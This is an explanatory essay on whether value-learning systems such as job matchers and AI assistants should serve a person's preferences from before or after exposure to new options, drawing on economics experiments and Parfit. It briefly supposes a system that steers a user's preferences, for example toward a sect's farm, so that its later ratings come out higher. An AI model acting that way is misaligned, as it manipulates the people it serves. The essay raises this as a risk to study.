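# Whose preferences should a value learner serve when new options change them: those held before exposure or after?

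## What is the choice between earlier and later preferences?

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their choices, ratings or statements and acts on the result. Examples include film recommenders, programs that match job seekers to vacancies, and an AI assistant that adapts to one user over months. Almost all value learners learn from people who have tried only some of the options open to them. When such a system gives someone a new option, her preferences may change, and she may then judge how well the system served her differently than she would have before. The choice is whether the system should serve her earlier preferences or her later ones.

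People face the same difficulty in their own lives. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes his long indecision over adopting a child. His current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might endorse the adoption. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a similar conflict for an AI assistant. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can't follow one request without going against the other.

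### Preferences, numbers and menus

A person's preferences rank options by which she would rather have. Utility numbers record that ranking, with higher numbers for options she likes more. If only the ranking matters, 10 and 6 carry no more information than 2 and 1. The gaps between the numbers become meaningful when she also ranks gambles. If a viewer's utilities are 10 for a thriller, 6 for a comedy and 2 for a documentary, then on the standard theory she is indifferent between the comedy for certain and a coin toss between the other two, because half of 10 plus half of 2 is 6. The zero point and the size of the unit are still arbitrary, so doubling all three numbers or adding five to each would describe the same preferences.

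A value learner has to work back to such numbers from what people do. One family of methods is inverse reinforcement learning, which Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe as inferring, from someone's behaviour, the reward function that she is trying to maximise. (A reward function assigns a number to each action.) Real people slip, so a common model makes the better options more probable without making them certain. For a person choosing from a menu, it gives the probability of picking option *a* as

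P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b)),

where R(a) is the value of *a* to her, β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her, and the sum runs over every option *b* on the menu. The system looks for the values of R that make her actual choices likely.

For familiar kinds of options, this can work with very little data. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents given people's descriptions of what they wanted with agents given records of their choices. An agent with no information about a person matched 65% of that person's later choices. On average, agents given records of choices did better than agents given descriptions, and two observed choices on well-selected questions were enough to do as well as the descriptions.

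But the sum in the formula covers only the options on the menu. An option that never appeared there has no term in the sum, so the record of choices is equally probable whether that option is worth 6, 12 or minus 100 to her. Watching her choose from the same menu many more times would not reveal its value. Recommender researchers call the practical side of this problem exposure bias. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) explain that a user may never have interacted with an item because the system never displayed it, not because she had no interest. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) applies the point to university libraries, where an ebook may be unopened because nobody has come across it.

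Working systems fill the gap by drawing on the behaviour of similar people. In matrix factorisation, for years the dominant technique, the system gives each user *u* a list of numbers p and each item *i* a list of numbers q, and fits both lists to everyone's past behaviour. It then predicts how much the user will like the item from the product p·q. A woman who has never been in a workshop can therefore receive a high score for workshop jobs because women with similar histories came to like them.

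If those other women gave their ratings after working in the workshop, the score is a guess about what she would think once she had worked there too. But people mostly click on things before experiencing them. A system that pools clicks with such ratings therefore mixes preferences from before and after the experience, probably without anyone having decided that it should.

### The woman, the piecework and the workshop

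Consider a job-matching system that serves a woman to whom nobody has ever offered anything but piecework at home. The system could place her in a workshop. These are her values:

| | Piecework at home | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 10 | 6 |
| After a placement | 4 | 12 |

If the system never places her, she keeps the first row for good.

Exposure means direct experience of an option that a person did not have or did not know before. Recommender engineers use the word more loosely, to mean displaying an item on a screen. The first row gives her pre-exposure preferences, which are how she ranks the two jobs before she has experienced the new one. The second gives her post-exposure preferences, which are how she ranks them afterwards.

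If the system leaves her where she is, she has a job she rates at 10, rates the alternative at 6, and is content with the decision. If it places her in the workshop, she has a job she rates at 12, rates going back at 4, and is also content. In either case, she endorses the situation she is in and would object to the other. The instruction to "give her what she wants" therefore has two answers. Her ratings in the first row favor home by four, and those in the second favor the workshop by eight.

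Asking her does not settle the choice, because she can answer only from the preferences in her current row of the table. A reliable forecast would not settle it either. If someone told her, truthfully, that she would come to love the workshop, she could reply that she does not want to become a person who loves it. Many people feel that way about a drug or a cult, but they may also feel that way about things they would be better off trying. The table does not distinguish between these cases.

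The theory of utility sketched above does not allow us to compare a number in one row with a number in the other. We therefore cannot argue that the woman should be placed because 12 is more than 10, that is, because she would get more of what she then wants if placed than of what she wants if not placed. If we doubled the first row, to 20 and 12, the earlier woman would still make the same choices and accept the same gambles, but comparing across rows would now favor the home outcome, 20 to 12. Saying that 12 beats 10 assumes that both selves measure on one scale. The example makes that assumption for convenience, and it will be questioned later. Comparisons within a row do not depend on it.

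The example also simplifies by leaving out wages, the workshop's owner and the woman's family, and by supplying a second row that no actual system would know in advance. It takes her first row at face value, although her 10 for piecework might be a deprivation-adapted preference, one lowered to fit poor options. The example is harder than Alice's case because the system's own decision settles which set of preferences the woman will end up with, whereas Alice changed her mind and the assistant had to respond.

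### Three events that look alike from outside

Suppose the woman goes to the workshop, stays, and turns down piecework when the system next offers it. An observer with only the record sees a switch from home to workshop, but at least three different events could explain it.

The first is that a constraint has lifted while her tastes have stayed the same. Perhaps her husband used to object to her working outside the house and has stopped. In that case, she has always valued the workshop with a quarrel every evening at 6, the workshop with the family's consent at 12, and home at 10. Only the version of the workshop available to her has changed, but the system's records list both versions as "workshop".

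Or she may have learned through experience what her existing tastes were, which is called preference discovery. In that case the second row was true of her all along, and the 10 and the 6 were estimates she made without having tried the alternative. This is more plausible for the workshop than for piecework, which she has known for years, though people sometimes learn what was wrong with a familiar thing by getting away from it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues build their mathematics on preference discovery. Their example is a film viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. One of their two models of such a learner has a fixed true reward function R\* and a running estimate of it. The estimate's total error must grow more slowly than time, so that the average error shrinks towards zero.

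The remaining possibility is preference change, in which she acquires new tastes rather than learning about her old ones. Each row was correct when she held it. At the workshop she made friends and got used to earning her own wage, and her idea of a good working day has changed. There is no fixed R\* for her estimates to approach, because what they were estimating has changed.

The three events call for different responses. If a constraint was lifted, the woman has only one ranking, so her earlier and later selves don't disagree. If she made a discovery, there are two rankings, but her earlier self has a good reason to defer to her later self, who has corrected a mistake that both would want corrected. The running example is hard only if her taste changed, because then neither ranking is a mistake and neither self has the other's reasons. Distinguishing a discovery from a change in taste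 requires special tests, because a record of her choices alone doesn't show which occurred.

*Learning from Job Offers about Labor Supply Constraints* (Ho, Jalota and Karandikar, 2025) reports a field experiment in West Bengal that comes close to the example and shows how hard the three can be to separate. The researchers offered short data-annotation jobs to randomly selected women who were outside the labour force, over two-thirds of whom had never worked for pay. Of the 1,250 women assigned to receive offers, 42% had said they would take a job and then proved unable to accept and start it. Later the researchers let 1,524 women choose between a job offer and a pressure cooker. In the group without earlier offers, a quarter chose the job and then did not start it, and so got neither. Among women who had received an earlier offer, the share was a fifth. Ho and colleagues think the women had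 mainly learned about outside constraints, such as what their husbands and in-laws would accept, and not about their own capabilities. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The effect was larger among women without the final say over their own work, as this explanation would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant.

So far this looks like people learning about constraints, but the main paper on the same project, Ho, Jalota and Karandikar's *Bringing Work Home* (2024), reports results that look more like a change in preferences. Women who first had the chance of a more flexible job were 5 percentage points more likely to start a less flexible one two or three months later. A job offer also made women's attitudes to gender roles slightly less traditional, by 0.05 standard deviations on average and 0.11 among those who began with more traditional views. Yet the children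 in these families were also 9 percentage points more likely to report that their fathers had helped with cooking, cleaning or childcare, so the constraints at home may have been loosening at the same time. If a woman then takes an office job, any of the three events could explain it, or all of them together.

### Why withholding an option is also a choice

A designer who never offers the workshop, hoping to stay out of the matter, still affects what the woman does and prefers, because in the example she stays at home and keeps her earlier preferences. Many people hold that changing somebody requires more justification than leaving her alone. This is a reason to set a higher bar for placing her in the workshop, but it does not make declining to place her neutral.

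Job-matching systems routinely withhold options because their purpose is to select. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) model a recommender as a score with a cut-off, so that the job seeker sees only the top fraction of vacancies. They note that designers typically tune the score to predict clicks, applications or hires rather than the job seeker's welfare, and they propose a score that combines how much she would like a job with her chance of getting it. But their model still assumes that she knows what a vacancy is worth to her as soon as she sees it. That is false for the woman in the example, so the cut-off affects which preferences she develops as well as which opportunities she misses.

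Suggesting new options to people can have measurable effects. In an experiment with 30,129 job seekers in 21 occupations with poor prospects, the Dutch public employment service told 20,125 of them about other occupations that might suit them. *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* (Belot, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for those who had no work at all and whose occupations were in long-term difficulty. After 18 months, employment was 5.2% higher and earnings were 6.4% higher among those who received the message than in the control group. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) reports that recommending occupations raised applications to them by about 21% among over-optimistic job seekers but had almost no effect on pessimistic ones. A message is not exposure in the sense defined above, so these experiments show that withholding suggestions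 affects people's working lives, but not how it affects their tastes.

Carroll and colleagues measure a system's influence on preferences by comparing it with an "inaction policy", under which the system does nothing and the person's preferences develop without it. This baseline is simple in the example, where the 10 and the 6 never change without a placement, but real preferences drift anyway. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a system already in use. A job-matching service that does not send the woman to the workshop will presumably send her the next batch of piecework. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how small distortions tend to compound when a system determines what users see and their reactions become new training data. The woman accepts the piecework because she is offered nothing else, and each acceptance raises the system's estimate of how much she likes it.

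The two decisions also leave different evidence. If the system places her at the workshop, it can learn from her later choices that she now ranks the workshop first. If it keeps her at home, she never forms the preferences in the second row, so the data will never contain evidence against that decision. Placing her also loses evidence, because after she has spent a year at the workshop, nobody can consult her as she was when she put piecework at 10.

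## Does exposure reveal a taste or create one?

If the woman's move from piecework to the workshop revealed a preference she already had, her two rankings measure the same preference, and a value learner has one target. If the move changed her preference, the learner has two targets.

Whether exposure reveals tastes or changes them affects how a system should treat its data, even before anyone decides which self it should serve. If exposure only reveals her tastes, the system has one set of preferences to learn, so it makes sense to pool all her choices and give the later ones more weight, because they draw on more experience. If exposure changes her tastes, pooling mixes two different sets of preferences. Averaging her values from before and after gives 7 for home and 9 for the workshop, a mild preference that she never held. The ratings of women already at the workshop are evidence about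 what she would enjoy now if working there only reveals tastes, but about the person she would become if it changes them.

### Tastes that never change

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone. Someone who hears a lot of good music usually comes to want more of it. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall attributed this to a change in the listener's tastes, but Stigler and Becker thought they could explain such changes in behaviour without assuming that tastes change.

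On their account, people do not want an hour of music for its own sake. They combine goods, time and skill to produce what they do want, which in this case is the appreciation of music:

U = U(M, Z), with M = M(t, S).

Here M is music appreciation, Z is everything else the person enjoys, t is the time she spends listening, and S is her stock of musical skill and training. Listening adds to S, and a larger S makes each later hour yield more M. The function U stays the same throughout.

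Suppose a unit of appreciation is worth 2 to her, and the best alternative use of an evening is worth 4. As a novice she gets one unit from an evening of Bach, so she has little reason to go except as an investment in her later enjoyment. After a year of concerts she gets three units, worth 6, and goes gladly. Her behaviour has changed, but she still values a unit of appreciation at 2. On Stigler and Becker's account, she now needs less time to produce each unit.

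If the workshop is like this, the woman's tastes did not change: her 6 was right when she could not yet do the work well, and her 12 is right now that she can. Assuming fixed tastes also puts the two numbers on a common scale, which they would otherwise lack, because a single function covers both periods. It then makes sense to ask whether her later enjoyment outweighs the effort of acquiring the skill.

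Stigler and Becker explain heroin use as they explain a taste for music, except that each dose reduces the user's capacity to get euphoria from later doses. His use can therefore grow while his euphoria shrinks. A system that counted only consumption would record rising demand for both Bach and heroin. Stigler and Becker suggest telling the two apart by how demand responds to price, with a strong response pointing to a beneficial habit and a weak one to a harmful habit.

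Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly. They defend it as useful, because an economist who blames a change in behaviour on tastes stops looking for the changes in prices and incomes that might explain it. That is good advice for forecasting demand, but it gives a value learner weaker evidence about any particular woman, because the method can turn almost any change of taste into a change of skill. If she starts to prefer the workshop, we can say that she now likes workshop days more or that she has become better at producing satisfaction from them, and both descriptions fit the same behaviour.

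Cultural economists have not settled on one explanation. *Demand* (2011), a handbook chapter on cultural consumption, lists both theories of accumulated skill and theories of "learning by consuming", in which people find out what they like. It also cites Italian survey data in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened mostly to popular music. Practice may have trained the musicians' ears or shown them what they already liked. People with broad tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument.

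### Estimating one's own tastes

According to *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), the economist Plott proposed in 1996 that people discover their preferences by learning what they need through reflection and practice, and that their choices become consistent as they do. In *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) formalize this idea by modeling the consumer as a statistician studying herself.

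Her tastes are a fixed list of numbers β, one for each good, and she does not know them. (The last section used β for how reliably a person chooses, which is a different quantity.) On day *t* she consumes a bundle x, which lists how much of each good she gets, and she experiences the utility

u = α + x′β + ε.

The term x′β multiplies each amount by its value to her and adds up the results. The baseline α is a number she knows, and ε is random noise with variance σ², such as the effect of a bad night's sleep. She remembers every bundle and how much she enjoyed it. Her estimate of her own tastes is the list of numbers that comes closest to reproducing those memories, in the sense of minimising the sum of squared errors. This is ordinary least squares, and the solution is

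β̂ = (X′X)⁻¹X′(u − α),

where X stacks the bundles in rows and u now stands for the list of remembered utilities. If each entry in X just records whether a good was present, the matrix X′X counts how often each good has appeared and how often each pair has appeared together.

Suppose the workshop consists of two goods, the work itself and the company of the other women, and set α to zero. If she always meets the two together, every bundle is (1, 1). Her days are worth about 12 to her, so she learns that the two values add up to about 12. But 9 for the work and 3 for the company fit her memories as well as 2 and 10. In the formula, every entry of X′X equals the number of days, so the matrix has no inverse and the equation has no unique solution. More days of the same kind would not help. If the system then offered her similar work that she would do alone, she could not tell from experience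 whether to accept. Della Lena and colleagues assume in their main analysis that goods have appeared in enough different combinations to avoid this extreme.

A milder version of the problem remains if she has spent eight days with both goods, one day working alone, and one day off with her colleagues. X′X then has 9 on the diagonal and 8 elsewhere. Inverting it shows that she can estimate the sum of the two values well, with a variance of 0.12σ², but their difference poorly, with a variance of 2σ². The total squared error of her two estimates averages about 1.06σ², compared with 0.4σ² if she had spent five days with each good alone.

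Because her estimates are linked, learning about one good also changes her estimate of the other. If she works alone for another day and enjoys it by 2.6 more than she expected, the formula raises her estimate of the work by 0.9 and lowers her estimate of the company by 0.8, even though she had no company that day. She already knows fairly well how much she enjoys the two together, so crediting more of that enjoyment to the work leaves less to credit to her colleagues. To an observer, she would seem to have lost some of her taste for company. Della Lena and colleagues point out that this kind of learning can reproduce the shifting and inconsistent evaluations that psychologists take as a sign that people construct preferences as they go.

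### Why more experience may teach her nothing

Whoever chooses her next day also chooses what she can learn from it. In this table each option counts as the same amount of experience, and the error is the total for her two estimates:

| What she does next | Expected squared error afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.059σ² |
| Work and company together, as usual | 1.056σ² |
| Work alone | 0.731σ² |
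| More work and less company than a reference day | 0.559σ² |

She learns almost nothing from another ordinary day, because it sharpens her estimate of the sum, which she already knows. Della Lena and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any number of goods. They call a bundle popularity-biased if it gives most weight to the goods she has most often met together with other frequently met goods. For a provider who does not know her tastes or her errors, offering such bundles is the most effective way to slow her learning. The last row is what they call a correlation-breaking bundle, which varies the goods in the direction she has experienced least. It is the best single step such a provider can take to speed her learning. A platform cannot recommend a negative amount of anything, but it can approximate this bundle by favouring items that have rarely appeared alongside the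 rest.

Her estimates reach her true tastes in the long run only if she keeps gaining information in every direction. In the example, the error would never fall below σ², however long the popularity-biased days continued. Della Lena and colleagues cite surveys that find a persistent popularity bias in recommender systems. Such a recommender could hold years of data on someone who is still badly mistaken about her own tastes.

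A provider who does know her errors can do more harm. If she overrates the work by 2 and underrates the company by 2, an equal mixture gives her on average the enjoyment she expected, so she has no reason to revise her estimates. If the provider tips the mixture slightly towards company, the day turns out better than she expected. She cannot tell which good made the difference, so she may raise both estimates, including the one that was already too high. Della Lena and colleagues apply their model to a monopolist who cares enough about future sales, and find that the firm corrects the customer's mistake when the better product would earn it more and preserves the mistake when the overrated product would.

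Even if tastes are fixed, later preferences are not automatically better evidence of them. They are better evidence when the exposure was varied, but may be worse when someone with a stake in the answer arranged it. Della Lena and colleagues assume that tastes are fixed, so their model is not evidence for that claim.

### One record, two histories

A record of choices can't show whether exposure revealed a taste or created one, because people choose based on what they currently think an option is worth to them. The woman picks home first and the workshop later whether her original numbers were mistaken estimates or her true values at the time.

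The same holds for longer records. In any history where a person learns about fixed tastes, she has an estimate of each option's value at each date. In a second history, those same values could be her true tastes on those dates. The formula from the last section, which turns values into choice probabilities, gives every choice the same probability in both histories. A value learner with only choice data could not distinguish them, however much data it had.

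To separate learning from changes in taste, we need a restriction on how people learn or on how their tastes move. Abdel Sadek and colleagues impose one by requiring the learner's average error to shrink towards zero. The least-squares model implies a similar restriction. After *n* days with a single good, the woman's estimate moves by only 1/(*n* + 1) of the next surprise, which is a third on the third day and about half a percent on the 201st. Learning would be a poor explanation if she reversed her ranking after two hundred days of varied work. It might still be a good one if those days had all been alike, because a single unusual day could teach her something the others could not.

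Another test is to vary the order of her experiences. The least-squares estimate is a sum over everything she has experienced, so shuffling the days leaves it unchanged. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns one group of women to a month in the workshop and then a month in an office, and another group to the same two months in reverse. If everyone is learning about fixed tastes in the way the model describes, the groups should on average rank the jobs alike afterward. If their rankings differ, the first job may have changed what the women wanted from the second. But people may also give too much weight to first impressions or forget the earlier month, and either habit would produce the same difference with no change in taste. Similar rankings would not prove that the women were discovering fixed tastes either, because each job could change a person's tastes by an amount that does not depend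 on which came first.

Daily ratings may be more informative. In the model, a workshop day is worth the same to her on average in the first week as in the twentieth, and only her forecasts improve. If she rates each day as she lives it, discovery therefore predicts that her average rating will stay flat while her expectations change. Preference change predicts that the ratings will move, as does Stigler and Becker's account of growing skill. The test requires the job to stay the same and her to use the scale in the same way throughout, which she may not do once she is used to better days. Even so, ratings contain information that choices do not, and a system could collect them with little effort.

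### Some switches are only noise

Before interpreting a change in someone's preference, we have to ask whether it would have changed anyway. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their answers without being given anything new. They showed participants pairs of hypothetical kidney patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes, and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that participants would not recognise them.

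Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid responses in at least three of the five sessions, which together took up to two weeks. On average, they deviated from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

Those rates are high enough to mislead a system that sees only one choice before exposure and one after. A person with stable preferences who makes a mistake with probability *p* on each choice will give two different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This happens in about one pair in nine at a 6% error rate, and nearly one in three at 20%. Job choices may be steadier than judgements about imaginary patients, but a single switch by the woman would still be weak evidence that she had discovered a preference or that her preferences had changed.

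Some of the instability had causes other than carelessness. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and found that the models agreed slightly less as the sessions grew further apart. They split the 404 participants at the median on two measures, how steady their answers were and how steady their fitted models were. On both measures, 147 people were above the median and 153 were below it. Many of those with steady answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them or because they were tired. People in the least steady group kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. AI models trained on their answers had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher than models trained on the steadiest group's answers, depending on the method.

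Keswani and colleagues conclude that even repeated choices from the same person could not show why she had changed, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. Their participants were laypeople making imaginary decisions over a few days, so the study is better evidence about noise than about how much moral views change over years.

Noise also accounts for part of a well-known puzzle in the study of risk. People often choose a safe gamble over a risky one and then put a higher price on the risky one, which looks like two different preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) re-examined 323 such experiments. The shares of people choosing the safe gamble looked largely consistent with stable but noisy preferences when the analysis accounted for the average preference in the population, but often looked inconsistent when it also accounted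 for the price each person had named. Noise therefore explains much of the apparent instability, though probably not all of it.

Other switches in preference recur regularly and have nothing to do with exposure. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* also examined shoppers' purchases of meat and vegetables, and found that food preferences in spring differed notably from those in autumn and winter. If a recommender introduced someone to asparagus in April, a value learner could easily mistake a seasonal change in taste for an effect of the recommendation.

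A randomised control group accounts for most of this, because mistakes and seasonal changes affect both groups alike. Researchers can then conclude that exposure had an effect on average, but not whether it changed the particular person a system is serving.

### Paying students to read uncensored news

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment that separated having an option from experiencing it. In late 2015 they recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing. They set aside 331 who already used tools to get around China's internet censorship, and randomly divided the other 1,476:

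| | No encouragement | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Usual censored internet | 185 | 328 |
| Free uncensored access | 313 | 650 |

Access meant an 18-month subscription to a tool that normally cost $25 a month. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, the students received newsletters describing foreign news sites. For the next two, they could win $2.50 in each of four quizzes, whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

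Access alone had almost no effect on what students read. Only about 55% activated the tool, whereas 86% of those who won a video subscription at the same time activated the subscription. Fewer than 5% of the active users in the access-only group regularly visited foreign news sites. The newsletters made little difference either, but the quizzes changed what students read. Students who had activated the tool and received encouragement were soon spending 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times*. For comparison, Chen and Yang note that paying subscribers in the United States averaged 12.9 minutes a week.

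The reading continued after the quizzes ended in March 2016. Over the following year, encouragement added an average of 3.4 minutes of reading a week across everyone with free access, including those who never activated the tool. Encouraged students became willing to pay 34% more for uncensored access, and when the free subscription ran out, 23% of them paid to renew it.

A value learner watching the 313 students who received only access would have concluded that they did not want foreign news, because they could read it for free and didn't. But encouragement was assigned at random, so the 650 students who received it had started out with much the same preferences. The choice formula would have misled the system even though the option was available, because the students had never tried it.

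Chen and Yang lean towards the view that the 650 students learned something about foreign news rather than acquired a taste for it. Before the experiment, students who already used such tools thought foreign outlets added more to domestic coverage than other students thought they did. The encouraged students moved towards that belief, while the control group did not. Someone who underrates a source never opens it, so she doesn't discover her mistake until somebody pays her to look. The students also read more when there was more to learn. They spent more than twice their average time on the *New York Times* in the weeks of the Panama Papers leak and of Donald Trump's call with Taiwan's president. Chen and Yang compare this with Dupas's 2014 finding that Kenyan villagers who had once received a subsidy for an antimalarial bed net would pay more for one a year later, mainly because they had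 learned what it was worth.

Chen and Yang say that their design cannot separate changes in belief from changes in preference. The students may have formed a habit of reading, or the first visit may have taken a mental effort that later visits did not. Chen and Yang point out that habit alone would not necessarily have changed the students' beliefs about the press. But a habit and a change of belief could have developed together. The researchers also did not randomise the order of the newsletters and the quizzes, so the study did not test whether order matters.

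Other changes in the students are harder to explain as learning about a news source. The encouraged group's trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than that of students who had not been reading foreign news. They were also more likely to think it important to live in a democracy, and the share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points, from a base of 21.1%. Lower trust might be a response to new facts. Caring more about democracy looks more like a change in what the students valued, though learning how democracy works could also lead someone to value it more.

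New beliefs are not always more accurate. The students predicted where the Shanghai stock index would stand at the end of 2017, with a bonus for accuracy. The encouraged students guessed 3,046, which was 317 points lower than the others' guess. The index closed at 3,307, so the encouraged students were 261 points too low despite being better informed, while the others were only about 56 points too high. One index in one year proves little, but this is a reason not to assume that every change after exposure corrects a mistake.

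### A month without Facebook

Chen and Yang stopped the payments but let the students keep their access to the news, so their experiment does not show whether the students' new interest would have survived losing that access. Withdrawing the option itself looks like a better test. What a person has learned about her tastes should remain after the option is gone, apart from ordinary forgetting, whereas a craving or a habit may fade. If the woman had to leave the workshop and a year later no longer wanted to go back, we would suspect that her liking for it had depended on being there.

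Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, withdrew an option that people already knew well. In a randomised experiment, they paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. These users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being. Once they were free to return, they used Facebook much less than before and valued it less.

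By the fading test, this looks like a habit that weakened while people were off Facebook. But the experiment also exposed them to a month without Facebook, which many regular users may not have tried in years. Their lower valuation might therefore reflect a discovery that they had always liked their evenings better without it. The rise in well-being fits both explanations, since people can feel better from breaking a habit or from correcting a mistake.

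Testing the woman by sending her home would have the same problem. She has done piecework for years, but never after experiencing the workshop. If she then lost interest in the workshop, it might be because her taste for it had faded, or because she had noticed for the first time what she liked about working at home.

The choice between the two explanations matters for valuing Facebook. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual measures, based on how much current users would accept to give up the service, may overstate its value to them. This follows easily if the month away corrected an error. If it changed users' tastes instead, the higher figure was right before the month away and the lower one is right after it.

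### Asking whether the earlier self was mistaken

The remaining evidence is what people say about themselves. If the woman says after some months at the workshop, "I had no idea what it was like," that suggests she discovered a taste she already had. If she says, "I knew what it was like, and back then I didn't want it," that suggests her taste changed. Her choices can't show which of these happened, so it is worth asking her.

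Her answer is hard to trust, though, because she gives it after the change, when she has reasons to see the change as progress and may no longer remember clearly how the earlier ranking felt. A convert to a cult will also say that he used to be mistaken, probably with more conviction than she does.

It would help to have her write down, before she starts, what she expects of the pay, the noise, the hours and how the supervisor will treat her. If she was wrong about these and her ranking changes once she finds out, she has good grounds for saying that her earlier self was mistaken. If the workshop is just as she predicted and she comes to prefer it anyway, missing facts about the workshop cannot explain the change. Chen and Yang did something close to this when they asked students, before and after, how much foreign outlets would add to a story they had already read in the domestic press.

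Even this misses one kind of ignorance, because she could predict every fact about the workshop correctly and still not know how it would feel to spend her days there. If finding out how it feels also changes her, as philosophers say of transformative experiences, then discovery and change happen together, and she could not have written down a prediction beforehand that would tell them apart.

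## Should the preferences held before exposure decide?

The simplest policy is for a job-matching system to go by what the woman wants now. It has to decide before anyone can know whether the workshop would teach her about her tastes or change them. At that point she rates piecework at 10 and the workshop at 6. She doesn't yet hold the later ranking of 4 and 12, and she never will if the system leaves her at home.

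### The self who can refuse

The system can ask the woman today whether she wants the placement, but it can at best forecast what she would say after a year there. We don't usually accept a forecast of gratitude in place of consent. For example, a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient on the grounds that most patients are glad afterwards.

Orthodox decision theory also favours the earlier self. *Preference Change*, by Strohmaier and Messerli, describes the philosopher Isaacs's view that someone whose preferences may change should simply maximise expected utility by her present beliefs and utilities. One defence is that practical reason consists in finding means to one's ends, and it makes no sense to pursue ends one has not adopted. She can still provide for her future preferences if she cares about them now. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, Luke realises that he will one day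 prefer fishing to working. If he already cares about what he will want, he may start saving now, and adding his later preferences to the calculation would count them twice. But if he resents the fisherman he expects to become, the view also permits him to save less so that he can't afford to stop working.

Another argument for using the preferences held before exposure is that a system can't improve its score by changing them. Suppose the system could also send the woman to a farm run by a sect. Today she rates the farm at 1, but after a month of the sect's teaching she would rate it at 15. A system that maximises her rating after the placement will choose the farm over the workshop, at 12. If it goes by today's ratings instead, it will leave her at home.

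*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) quotes a story by the philosopher L. A. Paul in which a vampire bites a vegetarian against her will, and she then says she loves being a vampire. Her sincere approval would pass the "as judged by themselves" test, which accepts an intervention if the people affected judge themselves better off for it. But the bite caused her approval, so her approval is poor evidence that the bite was justified.

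This protection weakens when a system makes many decisions about the same person. Her preferences before Wednesday's suggestion are partly the result of Tuesday's suggestion. A system that consulted only her latest preferences could lead her to the sect's farm in small steps, each of which she agreed to. To prevent this, it would have to keep relying on the preferences she had before it influenced her at all, and the longer it did so, the less they would reflect who she is. Holding her to those preferences after she would revise them is a separate failure called reward lock-in.

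### The nobleman's promise

People sometimes want others to hold them to their earlier preferences. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

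Many cases of self-binding are easier than the Russian's. A smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, whatever he says later. Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast before he hears the Sirens. Parfit thinks the friend and the sailors can ignore the later request because addiction or extraordinary temptation clouds the judgement of the person making it. But most of us believe that someone to whom we have made a promise can always release us from it if their judgement is clear. The Russian's judgement is clear, so by this rule his wife is free to consent.

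Parfit explains why she might still feel bound. On what he calls the Complex View of personal identity, a person's survival over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which vary in strength. Where they are weak, we may describe a life as a series of successive selves, much as historians divide a nation's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. The wife made her promise to the young man, so if that self no longer exists, the middle-aged man can't release her from it.

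Parfit says only that this view makes her attitude more plausible, but Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that it also undermines what the young man did. Parfit holds that a self can bind only itself by a promise. But the land will belong to the later self, so the young man is giving away somebody else's property. Beck adds that the husband has kept most of his memories and character traits, which should leave him some right to release his wife. She has presumably changed over the same twenty years, so her promise may bind her less.

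Suppose the politics were reversed, and a young conservative who expects to become a socialist makes his wife promise to stop him from giving his estate to the peasants. Readers who sided with the wife in the first case may feel less sure about siding with this one. If so, they were judging the first case by the value of the gift as much as by the authority of the earlier self.

The case shows that loyalty to an earlier self is intelligible and that a later request need not cancel it automatically, but not that this loyalty outweighs what the later man wants. Most users of a value learner are also not in the Russian's position. He foresaw the change, judged it to be a corruption, and asked for help in resisting its effects. Alice did something similar when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. If she is now asking for fast food because of a craving, she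 resembles the smoker, and the assistant can hold her to her instruction without any theory of successive selves. If she has calmly reconsidered how much her diet matters, the ordinary rule lets her withdraw the instruction. The woman at home never asked anyone to keep her as she is, so her 10 and 6 are not a promise that a system could hold her to.

### Can she value what she has never experienced?

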